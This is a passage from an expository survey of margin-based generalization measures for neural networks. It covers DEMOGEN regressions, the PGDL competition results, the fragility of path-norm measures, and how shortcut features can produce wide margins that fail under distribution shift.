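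The output-only regression uses the margins of Bartlett and colleagues and has five features. To make the comparison fairer, Jiang and colleagues cut their regression to its four best features, and it still reached 0.89 on the nine-layer networks. They omitted the output-only comparison for the ResNets because it was unclear how to apply the spectral bound to skip connections.

Combining layers helped most with the ResNets on CIFAR-10, where no single layer exceeded 0.44 but the four together reached 0.87. The most informative layer was the latest hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and the earliest on CIFAR-100, so anyone who measured only one layer would have had to know in advance which one to pick.

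Normalization made less difference than the AlexNet experiments might suggest, because the regression can largely cancel changes of scale by itself. A change of scale at one layer adds the same constant to all five of its logarithms, and that constant cancels if the layer's five coefficients sum to zero. In the published coefficients for the nine-layer networks, the sums for the four layers lie between −0.07 and 0.05, although individual coefficients are as large as 3.8 in size. The regression therefore relies mainly on the shape of each distribution, such as how far the upper quartile lies above the median, and much less on the overall width of the margins. Some coefficients are even positive, so the regression that produced an $R^2$ of 0.94 can predict a larger gap when one quartile increases and the others stay fixed. In the example networks that Jiang and colleagues plot, the hidden-layer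 margins do get wider as test accuracy rises, while the input margins get slightly narrower.

The design of the pool somewhat inflates these numbers. Jiang and colleagues applied heavy weight decay to some networks to get small gaps, which lowered those networks' training accuracy below the ceiling. Training accuracy alone would therefore have partly predicted the gap, but the comparisons do not include a regression on it. Jiang and colleagues also trained every configuration two or three times, so if they split the pool at random, a held-out network usually had a near-copy among the networks used for fitting.

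Single regressions across both architectures and both datasets also fitted well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93 for the whole pool. The data for these regressions included examples of every architecture and dataset. A later competition set the harder task of predicting the gap for a kind of network not represented in the data.

### Ruling out the training settings

Before that competition, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) examined how a correlation across a pool of networks can mislead in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. Mouton (2024) explains their reasoning and proposed tests in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*.

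A single rank correlation can hide a measure's failure on some hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate (the step size) and the batch size (the number of examples per step). Suppose a measure ranks networks correctly when they differ in learning rate but at random when they differ in batch size. Its rank correlation with the generalization gap can still be high across a pool of networks that differ in both.

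One remedy is to compare only networks that differ in a single setting. For example, two learning rates, two batch sizes and two optimizers give eight networks. To test a measure on learning rate, we form the four pairs that share a batch size and an optimizer, compute Kendall's rank correlation in each pair, and average the results. Repeating this for batch size and optimizer shows for which settings the measure works.

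This still leaves open whether the measure carries information of its own. A higher learning rate might both widen the margins and shrink the gap, without the margins having any part in the improvement. The competition therefore used a stricter score. Take any two networks, and let $V_\mu$ record which has the higher value of the measure and $V_g$ which has the larger gap. Then

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \min_{S} \frac{I(V_\mu ; V_g \mid S)}{H(V_g \mid S)}.$$

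The numerator is the mutual information, which measures how much $V_\mu$ tells us about $V_g$ when we already know the hyperparameters in $S$. The denominator is the uncertainty about $V_g$ that remains once we know $S$, which is the most the numerator can be. Because we take the minimum over all pairs of hyperparameters, a measure must stay informative whichever two we already know to score well.

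The scores look low compared with ordinary correlations. If a measure orders a share $p$ of pairs correctly in every group, its score is $100\,(1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p) \log_2 (1-p))$, which is 0 for $p = 0.5$, about 19 for $p = 0.75$ and about 53 for $p = 0.9$. The score ignores direction, so a measure that orders 90% of pairs wrongly also scores about 53.

### The 2020 competition

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) describe the contest, Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*. Competitors submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with larger generalization gaps. The organizers ran the code on networks the competitors could not see.

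PGDL suits the question of perfect accuracy better than DEMOGEN. Mouton reports that all 550 PGDL networks had a training accuracy of at least 99%, so ranking them by generalization gap is practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy. Jiang, Foret and colleagues note that two networks with the same architecture and regularization could both reach 100% training accuracy yet differ by up to 20 points in test accuracy, depending on the optimizer, learning rate or batch size.

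The winners were Natekar and Sharma (2020), who describe their entry in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. Two of the three measures they submitted to the final round were hidden-layer margins. They used the formula and normalization of Jiang and colleagues but replaced the regression with an average of the distribution's summary statistics, because in practice one may not have a pool of networks to fit a regression on. They also measured the margins on altered images. One version used images that were flipped, zoomed or changed in contrast, and the other used equal blends of two training images from the same class. They argued that two networks may classify both the original and the altered images correctly, with equal margins on the originals, yet have different margins on the altered ones.

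The winning measure in PGDL multiplied an index of how tightly each class clusters in the activations by the network's error on blended images, and was not itself a margin. The table compares it with the margin on blended images. PGDL has no Task 3.

| Task | Images | Architecture | Range of test accuracy | Winning measure | Margin on blended images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | VGG-like | 66.8–86.3% | 0.0 | 1.1 |
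| 2 | House numbers | Network in Network | 70.3–95.1% | 32.1 | 47.3 |
| 4 | CINIC-10 | Fully convolutional | 53.9–67.9% | 31.8 | 43.2 |
| 5 | CINIC-10 | Fully convolutional | 25.3–66.7% | 15.9 | 34.6 |
| 6 | Flowers | Network in Network | 58.4–73.9% | 44.0 | 11.5 |
| 7 | Pets | Network in Network | 44.8–51.8% | 12.6 | 22.0 |
| 8 | Clothing | VGG-like | 90.4–93.6% | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | CIFAR-10, augmented | Network in Network | 84.4–93.1% | 25.9 | 20.8 |

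Competitors could download Tasks 1 and 2 and see their scores on Tasks 4 and 5 during the contest, but only Tasks 6 to 9 decided the result. On the first four tasks, the margin averaged 31.6 and the winning measure 19.9. On the last four, the margin averaged 13.9 and the winning measure 22.9. Nearly all of that final lead comes from the flowers task. Without it, the winning measure averages 15.9 and the margin 14.7.

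The margin's two near-zero scores are on Tasks 1 and 8, the only two with VGG-like networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers followed by one or two dense layers. The margin did much better on Task 9, which also uses CIFAR-10, so the images do not explain the failure on Task 1. The accuracies of the Task 1 networks differ by almost 20 points, so a narrow range of accuracies does not explain it either. By the formula above, a score of 1.1 corresponds to ordering about 56% of pairs correctly, and 47.3 to about 88%. Two tasks are too few to attribute the failures to the architecture with confidence, but they show how much a measure's success can depend on which networks are compared.

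Natekar and Sharma also scored margins on the unaltered training images for the two downloadable tasks, getting 1.9 on CIFAR-10 and 40.0 on the house numbers. Altering the images raised the score on the house numbers, but on CIFAR-10 the blended images did slightly worse than the unaltered ones. An older measure, the product of spectral norms divided by the output margin, scored 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on the house numbers. As in DEMOGEN, hidden layers were far more informative than the output on the house numbers, but neither helped on the VGG-like CIFAR-10 networks.

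Overfitting to the visible tasks was a general problem. Mouton, citing the organizers' later review, *Methods and Analysis of The First Competition in Predicting Generalization* (2021), reports that the winning team's score dropped by 41% on the held-out tasks and the runner-up's by 76%. The 41% appears to come from comparing two different measures, the blended-image margin, which averaged 38.9 on Tasks 4 and 5, and the winning clustering measure, which averaged 22.9 on the final tasks. The margin itself fell by 64% between those two sets of tasks. The review found that measures based on altered images were especially prone to overfitting, because an alteration that suits one dataset may not suit another and some of the networks had already been trained on such alterations.

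### A generated test set as a rival

A competing approach predicts test accuracy without examining the network's hidden layers. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) uses a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce new images resembling its training data, to create an artificial test set. A classifier's accuracy on this set predicts its accuracy on real new images. On every task involving CIFAR-10 or VGG-like networks, including the two on which hidden-layer margins failed, this method far outperformed all the solutions from the competition's top three teams.

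Mouton reports an average score of 50.9 for accuracy on generated images across the first four tasks, compared with 31.6 for the blended-image margin. The method has no scores for the flowers and pets, whose 2,040 and 3,680 training images were too few to adapt the generator satisfactorily. Generating images also takes more computation than measuring margins, for which Natekar and Sharma found 1% of the training images sufficient. Mouton also objects that accuracy on generated images doesn't connect generalization with any property of the network. This is a serious objection for someone who wants to understand why networks generalize, but it matters much less to someone who only wants a warning.

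Researchers could have tuned the generated test set, and other measures from after the contest, on the tasks meant to be held out, because the organizers had already published all eight tasks. Mouton regards only the three scores that Natekar and Sharma obtained on the final tasks as fully reliable, because the team used each of its three attempts on a different measure instead of adjusting one.

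### When margins rank networks badly

Mouton then systematically tested input and hidden margins on the PGDL networks. Hidden margins predicted test accuracy better than input margins, which were generally not predictive. But in many cases, even hidden margins did not correlate strongly with test error.

A network's average margin is hard to interpret without knowing what kind of noise, if any, was in its training data. Mouton trained networks on images with wrong labels and, separately, on images with added random noise. Mislabeled images ended up very close to the decision boundary. Images with added noise also had smaller margins than clean ones, and clean images had smaller margins in networks trained with these noisy images than in networks trained only on clean data. The two kinds of noise had very different effects on a network's overall margin.

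*Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) gives a more general explanation for the failure of input margins. The input margin is the length of the shortest path to the boundary, and that path may run in a direction in which real images hardly vary. Suppose the images in a dataset vary by about 10 units along one direction and by 0.01 along another, and the boundary is 3 units from a given image along the first and 0.1 along the second. The input margin is at most 0.1, but new images from the same source will almost never differ from this one by 0.1 in the second direction, so the distance of 3 is more relevant to test accuracy.

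Their remedy is to search for the boundary only along the dataset's principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most. These "constrained margins" were generally more predictive on PGDL than every other margin measure Mouton compared, including hidden margins, and also outperformed other recent measures. So the hidden layers may not be essential. Part of the advantage of hidden margins could be that a trained network has already suppressed many of the directions in which images don't vary, but Mouton leaves the reason open. An attacker can still use the short distance of 0.1, so a margin that predicts test accuracy well may be the wrong one for assessing vulnerability to adversarial inputs.

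### Changing only the optimizer

PGDL tests whether a measure changes with test accuracy. One can also require that the measure stay constant when test accuracy does. Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many generalization measures fail this second requirement, and they call such measures fragile.

Zhang and Louis build on two large comparisons, the 2019 work of Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues and *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* by Dziugaite and colleagues (2020). Both found that no single measure explains generalization under every change to the training procedure. Such comparisons often check only whether the measure and the test error move in the same direction. A measure could pass that check and still change a thousandfold for a trivial change in error. Gastpar and colleagues (2023) instead judge measures by tightness, meaning how close a bound comes to the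 true error. *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* shows that no bound can be uniformly tight for networks with many more weights than training examples. Zhang and Louis therefore treat the measures as diagnostics and ask how steady they are.

The main experiments concern the path norm of a ResNet-50 trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Computing the path norm means squaring every weight, feeding in an input of all ones, adding up the outputs, dividing by the number of training examples and taking the square root. Doubling the weights in one layer and halving those in the next doesn't change the path norm, so it seems a good candidate for a stable measure.

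With stochastic gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near $10^5$ for small training sets and fell steadily as the training set grew. Zhang and Louis then switched to Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, at the same learning rate. The path norm dropped to around 0.1 and no longer rose or fell steadily with training set size. When they lowered Adam's learning rate to 0.001, the path norm started between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. The test error barely differed between the three setups. Dividing the path norm by the margin did not remove the swings.

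The trend with label noise was just as unreliable. As Zhang and Louis corrupted more of the training labels, the path norm of networks trained with stochastic gradient descent fell at a learning rate of 0.001 but rose at 0.1. What a large path norm seemed to mean therefore depended on the learning rate.

Zhang and Louis also followed the measures during training. Under stochastic gradient descent, the network first reached 100% training accuracy at about epoch 27 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and the path norm then slowly declined. Under Adam, it reached 100% at about epoch 114, and the path norm kept rising afterwards. A likely cause is that increasing the output scores can always lower the usual training loss a little further, even when every answer is right. Adam tends to amplify this growth.

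Zhang and Louis's strictest test changes a network's weights without changing its function. Some networks normalize their activations so that multiplying all the trainable weights by a constant does not change the output. For these networks, they prove that replacing a fixed learning rate with an exponentially growing one, and adjusting the weight decay to match, gives identical predictions at every step but ever larger weights. In their experiments, the path norm and several other measures grew by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed nearly constant.

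### How margins themselves fared

The appendix evaluates margins themselves, with more favorable results. It uses the inverse margin, proportional to $\sqrt{n}/\gamma$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\gamma$ is a low percentile, such as the tenth, of the output margins on the training set. Under both optimizers, this measure fell quickly early in training and then stayed near a floor, which was slightly higher for Adam. It did not keep drifting after training accuracy reached 100%.

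The inverse margin did not always fall smoothly as the training set grew. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam, it fell smoothly at a learning rate of 0.001, but at 0.01 it stalled partway before falling again, with no matching kink in the accuracy curve. In a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, Adam produced a bump after about 1,000 training examples, but stochastic gradient descent did not.

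To compare measures, Zhang and Louis trained three architectures on two datasets with seven learning rates, two optimizers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They picked out pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and computed the typical factor by which each measure differed within a pair. The factor can be recovered from their spread statistic, the median absolute difference in natural logarithms:

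| Measure | Spread | Typical factor between networks with nearly equal test error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0 | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 0.207 | 1.23 |
| Path norm divided by margin | 0.945 | 2.6 |
| Path norm | 1.073 | 2.9 |
| Product of spectral norms divided by margin | 65.3 | about $10^{28}$ |

The last row shows the main ingredient of the spectral bound on AlexNet. Leaving out the margin changes its spread only from 65.3 to 65.5, so the instability comes from the norms. The first row shows that steadiness alone does not make a measure useful, since the number of parameters, like the VC dimension, is the same for any two networks of the same architecture. Zhang and Louis make this point about their own preferred bound, which depends on the architecture and the data but not on the trained weights. It tracks the difficulty of a dataset well but does not reflect differences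 that the optimizer causes.

The audit does not include the hidden-layer margins of Jiang and colleagues. Zhang and Louis mention whole margin distributions as a possible answer to their criticism, and reply that even normalized and margin-aware measures flip under mild changes. But the margin-aware measures that flip most dramatically contain weight norms. Hidden-layer margins normalized by total variation would pass the test with growing weights, because the distance to the boundary and the spread of the activations grow by the same factor. How these margins respond to a change of optimizer remains untested.

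Calling a measure fragile because it varies between networks with equal test error is also problematic. Such variation makes it a worse predictor of test error, but could be what is needed to predict a failure that the test does not cover. The BERT models of McCoy and colleagues had nearly equal test scores but failed to very different degrees on unfamiliar sentences, so a measure that stayed constant across them would have been useless as a warning. Only the experiment with growing weights shows that a difference in the measure is irrelevant, because its two networks give identical answers to every input.

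### A pool of networks and a single network

Developers often have one trained network and want to know whether to trust it. A high correlation across a pool of networks doesn't tell them that, and it depends partly on which networks were chosen for the pool. Suppose a regression predicts the generalization gap with a typical error of 2 percentage points. If the gaps in the pool have a standard deviation of 10 points, $R^2$ is $1 - 4/100 = 0.96$. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, $R^2$ is $1 - 4/6.25 = 0.36$, although the predictions are equally accurate. In DEMOGEN, the ResNets on CIFAR-10 had by far the narrowest range of gaps and also the lowest $R^2$, and Jiang and colleagues suspected that the lack of variety made the fit less regular.

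The regression can predict the gap for a single new network, but only after someone has trained a pool of similar networks and measured their gaps on labeled test data. The new network could usually be tested on the same data, so the regression would save effort mainly when a team screens many candidates of a familiar kind or must keep its test set untouched. Without a pool, as in PGDL, a margin can only rank networks against one another. Nobody has established a normalized margin below which a network should count as unsafe.

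All these measures also condense the training set into a few numbers per network. They estimate how many new images a network will misclassify, but not which ones, and the estimate applies only to images from the same source as the training data.

Two networks with nearly equal test error typically had inverse output margins that differed by a factor of 1.23. A 20% narrower margin is therefore no reason to expect one network to have a higher test error than another.

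## Wide margins built on shortcut features

New images from the same source as the training data usually contain the same shortcuts, so a margin can predict test accuracy but still be a poor guide to accuracy when the data change.

Suppose the label is +1 or −1. A stable feature always equals the label, while a shortcut feature equals three times the label in the training data but may not later. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts +1 if the sum is positive. If the weight vector has length 1, the sum times the label is the input margin.

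Weighting the stable and shortcut features 1 to 3 gives the widest possible margin, $(1 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 3)/\sqrt{10} = 3.16$. Using only the stable feature gives a margin of 1. Both classifiers label the training data perfectly. If the shortcut's sign reverses, the mixed classifier's score becomes $(1 - 9)/\sqrt{10} = -2.53$, so it is always wrong, while the stable classifier is still always right.

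| | Mixed classifier (1 to 3) | Stable feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in training | 3.16 | 1 |
| Error rate with random noise of standard deviation 1 in each feature | 0.08% | 16% |
| Margin when the shortcut is zero | 0.32 | 1 |
| Margin when the shortcut reverses | −2.53 | 1 |

The mixed classifier's margin of 3.16 is correct as a distance, since no shorter change to the input can alter its decision. This is why it handles random noise so much better than the stable classifier. But reversing the shortcut changes its value from 3 to −3, which moves the input by 6. That move is parallel to the stable classifier's boundary, so it doesn't change the stable classifier's decision, even though the margin there is only 1. The stable feature contributes only 0.32 of the mixed classifier's margin. The shortcut contributes the other 2.85, which becomes −2.85 after the reversal.

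### Why training widens the margin

Classifiers usually learn by minimizing the logistic loss or its multiclass version. For an example with score $m$ in favor of its label, the logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. This loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out which direction the weights take. For a linear classifier, data that some linear boundary separates perfectly, and a small enough fixed step size, they proved that the weights after $t$ steps are

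$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t).$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1, and it points in the maximum-margin direction. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows so slowly that the first term eventually dominates.

This happens because examples with low scores influence the updates much more than examples with high scores. When an example's score $m$ is large, its influence on the weights is about $e^{-m}$, so an example with score 2 has about 20 times as much influence as one with score 5. Doubling the weights changes the scores to 4 and 10 and the ratio to about 400. Eventually, almost all of the influence comes from the examples nearest the boundary, which determine the maximum-margin solution.

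In the two-feature example, every training point pushes the weights in the direction (1, 3), so gradient descent from zero reaches the 1-to-3 ratio in a single step. But convergence is usually very slow. For almost all datasets, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks like $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, so halving it can require increasing the number of steps from a thousand to a million.

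The theorem covers linear classifiers and, under restrictive conditions, a single layer of a deep network. Soudry and colleagues warn that other optimizers, such as Adam, change the bias, although Wang and colleagues later proved that Adam has a similar bias toward maximum margins.

### When some training examples contradict the shortcut

Nothing in the two-feature training data shows which feature is the shortcut. Real datasets usually contain a few counterexamples, such as a cow on sand when most cows stand on grass. If we add one counterexample to the two-feature data, with label +1, a stable feature of 1 and a shortcut of −3, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut entirely. Its margin drops from 3.16 to 1, even though reversing the shortcut no longer affects its predictions.

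Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why classifiers rely on shortcuts even when a stable feature predicts the label perfectly and some examples contradict the shortcut. One of their answers is that these counterexamples are often easier than the other examples to classify from the stable feature, because there are fewer of them and so fewer hard cases.

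Suppose the counterexample has a stable feature of 5 instead of 1. The maximum-margin classifier now weights the stable feature and the shortcut in a 3 to 2 ratio, and both kinds of example have a margin of 2.50. The classifier gets the counterexample right but misclassifies an ordinary example whose shortcut is reversed, with a margin of −0.83.

Nagarajan and colleagues turned this into a bound. Let $r$ be the length of the weight vector needed to classify only the counterexamples from the stable features, divided by the length needed for all examples. If the shortcut is +1 or −1 and every example must score at least 1, the shortcut's weight satisfies

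$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \le w_{\text{shortcut}} \le \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

With $r = 0.01$, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the shortcut lowers a score by twice that weight, so an ordinary example's score falls from 1 to −0.6 or less. With $r = 0.9$, the weight is at most 0.11, and the same example's score stays above 0.7.

They also tested deep networks. In one experiment they drew a colored line on CIFAR-10 images, and the color matched the class only during training. A ResNet's accuracy fell by roughly 10 percentage points or more when the color no longer matched the class. In another, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, regardless of the animal. Accuracy fell by roughly 20 points or more when all the test photographs had the green tint.

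Stopping training after a finite time adds a second problem. Early on, all examples affect the updates about equally, so the model puts substantial weight on a shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time. Later updates are too small to remove that weight quickly. Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect by copying the examples that agreed with the shortcut until they outnumbered the counterexamples ten to one. Copying doesn't change the maximum-margin boundary, yet networks trained on the imbalanced data relied more on the shortcut. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) describes similar leftover weight on a shortcut in a linear classifier whose maximum-margin direction uses only the stable feature.

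### Networks that settle for the simplest feature

Nonlinear networks can also end up with a much smaller margin than the data allow. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly but differ in simplicity, measured by the number of linear pieces a classifier needs to use the feature. A linear feature needs one piece, while a "five-slab" feature, whose values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes, needs four.

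Shah and colleagues' main synthetic dataset had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. To test which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link to the label. They then scored the network by the area under the precision-recall curve, a ranking measure similar to AUROC. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the score from 1.0 to 0.5, the same as guessing. Shuffling all 49 slab features left it at 1.0. The networks could have learned the slab features, because they reached 100% accuracy with them when the linear feature was absent.

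The result was the same for images that put a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard architectures reached 100% accuracy by relying only on the digit, even though a network trained on the vehicle half alone reached 95.4%. Swapping the vehicles left the logits almost unchanged, so neither the logit margin nor the confidence would reveal a mismatch between digit and vehicle.

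Ignoring features reduces a classifier's margin. A classifier that averages the evidence from all $d$ features has a margin on the order of $\sqrt{d}$, because an attacker has to change many of them, whereas the margin of a classifier that uses one feature does not grow with $d$. When Shah and colleagues searched for a single small perturbation that would fool a network on most inputs, 99.6% of the perturbation they found was on the linear feature.

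This preference can reduce ordinary test accuracy. In one dataset, the linear feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each seven-slab feature could predict all of them. The networks still used only the linear feature and scored about 94–95% on new data, although their training accuracy was above 98%. Neither ensembles nor adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs) made the networks use the complex features.

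*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) shows how a shortcut can prevent a network from learning the real rule. In its data, the label depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign, and a third coordinate is a linear shortcut. The network learns the shortcut first, which gives most examples wide margins. Under the logistic loss, the gradient from an example with margin $m$ is scaled by $1/(1 + e^m)$, which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.007 at a margin of 5. The examples that fit the shortcut then contribute little to learning the real rule.

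LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that as the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on counterexamples. The proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink toward zero. Their preliminary evidence suggests that when this share is constant, the network eventually learns the real rule too, but keeps the shortcut.

Other studies also suggest that networks need not rely on the simplest feature. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digit-and-vehicle images and finds networks that attend to the vehicle when the top-ranked spectral components serve as the most important features. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) find that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training data grow, once the better predictions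 justify the added complexity.

Preferring stronger features can even help. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position indicated the correct label. Stochastic gradient descent learned the stronger feature first, while Muon, a newer optimizer, learned both together. On digits without the pixel, gradient descent did better if the pixel had been faint in training, and Muon did better if it had been bright. This difference between the optimizers may depend on batch size, because *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that Muon also learns stronger features first when batches are small.

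### Losses that favor uniform margins

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) blame shortcut learning on the preference for wide margins itself. In their linear task, a stable feature always equals the label, and a shortcut of +10 or −10 has the label's sign in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. Another 298 features are noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% training accuracy but less than 40% test accuracy. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut matched the label's sign and about 30% of those where it didn't.

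The model had used the shortcut for most of the training data and memorized the counterexamples by their noise. Memorizing them takes little weight. Summing the counterexamples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, gives weights that raise every counterexample's score roughly in proportion to the number of noise features. The scores of other examples shift randomly, by amounts that grow only with the square root of that number. Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature if the shortcut is large enough, there are enough noise features, and fewer than 10% of the examples are counterexamples.

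Their remedy is to aim for equal margins on all training examples. In this task, equal scores on ordinary examples and counterexamples rule out the shortcut, because it would raise one group's scores and lower the other's. With more examples than features, they prove that only the stable feature remains. One of their four losses adds a penalty on the squared output $f$, an earlier method called spectral decoupling:

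$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-yf}) + \lambda f^2.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, this loss is lowest at a score of about 1.18 and rises beyond it, so using a shortcut to push the scores of easy examples past that point does not reduce the loss.

Puli and colleagues tested the losses on hair color in celebrity photographs (CelebA), birds on land or water backgrounds (Waterbirds), and toxic online comments (CivilComments). The table shows accuracy on the worst group, the combination of label and shortcut on which the model was least accurate. Group labels mark the shortcut in each validation example and help in choosing the training settings.

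| Training loss | Group labels for tuning | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | Yes | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Standard | No | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

The other three losses also beat standard training on every dataset, with and without group labels. The results are averages over only two random seeds, and the worst groups still have error rates of about 20–30%. Tuning ordinary settings can matter just as much. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay shifted standard training's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points.

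Uniform margins can't identify a shortcut that no training example contradicts. In the original two-feature example, every linear classifier gives all examples the same margin. Uniform margins also fail in the variant with a counterexample whose stable feature is 5, because a classifier that weights the features 3 to 2 has uniform margins but still relies on the shortcut. The proof by Puli and colleagues avoids this problem because their stable feature has the same strength in every example.

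Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the preference for wide margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning. They analyze linear networks trained with squared error on clusters of examples. If the cluster centers are perpendicular and have length 1, the weight on a cluster's direction has size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k}{v + \pi_k},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $v$ is the average variance within clusters. Take a cluster with 45% of the data that fits the shortcut, and one with 5% that contradicts it. With $v = 1$, the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the shortcut's direction has more than six times the influence. With $v = 0.01$, they are 0.98 and 0.83. The imbalance therefore depends on the spread within clusters, even though squared error does not reward ever wider margins.

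Lim and colleagues also prove that a very strong spectral-decoupling penalty makes the logistic loss converge to the same boundary as squared error, which still uses the shortcut. This is consistent with the proof by Puli and colleagues, which assumes a noise-free stable feature that lets a linear classifier give every example exactly the same score. When the spread within clusters makes equal scores impossible, penalizing wide margins reduces one cause of shortcut use but leaves another.

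### Too little margin or too much

Shah and colleagues find margins that are too small, while Puli and colleagues blame training for maximizing them. Their conclusions differ partly because they compare different classifiers. Puli and colleagues consider linear features, for which gradient descent approaches the widest margin. The wide-margin solution that Shah and colleagues consider needs nonlinear slab features, which their networks never learned.

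The other part is which features would supply the extra margin. Suppose the two-feature example had ten stable features instead of one, each equal to the label. The maximum-margin classifier would have a margin of $\sqrt{10 + 9} = 4.36$, and reversing the shortcut would reduce it to $(10 - 9)/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$, so it would still classify correctly. A classifier that used only the shortcut would go from a margin of 3 to −3, so the classifier with the wider margin is safer in this case. The datasets of Shah and colleagues resemble this case, with 49 complex features that could together outweigh the simple one. In the task of Puli and colleagues, the shortcut is ten times as large as the single stable feature.

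The size of a feature also depends on its units. If we record the shortcut in units ten times as large, its value drops from 3 to 0.3. The maximum-margin classifier then weights the features in the ratio 1 to 0.3, and its margin is 1.04 in training and 0.87 after the reversal. Changing the units has made the classifier robust to the reversal while cutting its training margin by two-thirds.

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximum-margin classifiers generally favor directions in which the data vary most. Whitening removes the correlations between features and rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions. Holstege and colleagues prove that maximizing the margin after whitening amounts to minimizing the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or more. This penalizes needlessly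 large margins, much like the losses of Puli and colleagues.

In their synthetic test, the shortcut had five times the scale of the stable feature and agreed with the label in 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. Whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy, even on the worst group, when there were fewer noise features than training examples. Whitening would not help in the original two-feature example, where the two features always move together, so the data vary in only one direction.

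### Reading a margin as safety

Wide margins inside a network do sometimes accompany robustness under shift. In *Maximiser la marge pour une détection robuste des photomontages*, Simon de Kergunic, Abecidan and colleagues (2025) studied a detector of spliced photographs. Three copies trained with different seeds all scored 84% on ordinary test images, but averaged 66%, 72% and 74% on 20 versions of those images altered by denoising, sharpening and compression.

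Simon de Kergunic and colleagues then trained the detector 200 times with different settings and kept the 138 models that reached at least 75% on the original source. They measured hidden-layer margins by the method of Jiang and colleagues. Models with wider margins generally lost less accuracy on the processed images, especially when the researchers squared the margin statistics to give large ones more weight. Only margins at the first and last layers were informative. The processing can weaken the traces the detector uses, but it does not systematically swap the cues for "authentic" and "spliced", so it is closer to the noise in the two-feature example than to the reversal.

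Uneven margins can also reveal which training examples contradict a shortcut. *ProME* (2026) splits the training examples at the median of their margins relative to class prototypes. These counterexamples made up 68% of the low-margin group and 1% of the high-margin group. On Waterbirds, training with this split gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.3%. Splitting by the ordinary training loss, a simpler signal, was nearly as useful, giving 86.8%. Neither split can help when the training data contain no counterexamples.

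To interpret a margin under shift, one has to know which features supply it and how the shift will change them. For a linear classifier, suppose the stable features contribute $m_s$ and the shortcut contributes $m_c$, and the shift multiplies the shortcut by a factor $c$. The new margin is

$$m_{\text{new}} = m_s + c\,m_c.$$

The mixed classifier has $m_s = 0.32$ and $m_c = 2.85$, so it stays correct as long as $c$ is above −0.11. It therefore stays correct if the shortcut disappears, but not if the shortcut reverses at even one-eighth of its original strength. This threshold can't be calculated from the total of 3.16 alone.

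A deep network's margin rarely splits neatly into contributions from separate features. Shah and colleagues' shuffling test can show whether a network relies on a feature, but only if someone already suspects that feature and can change it without changing the others.

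## Logit margins and vulnerability to adversarial images

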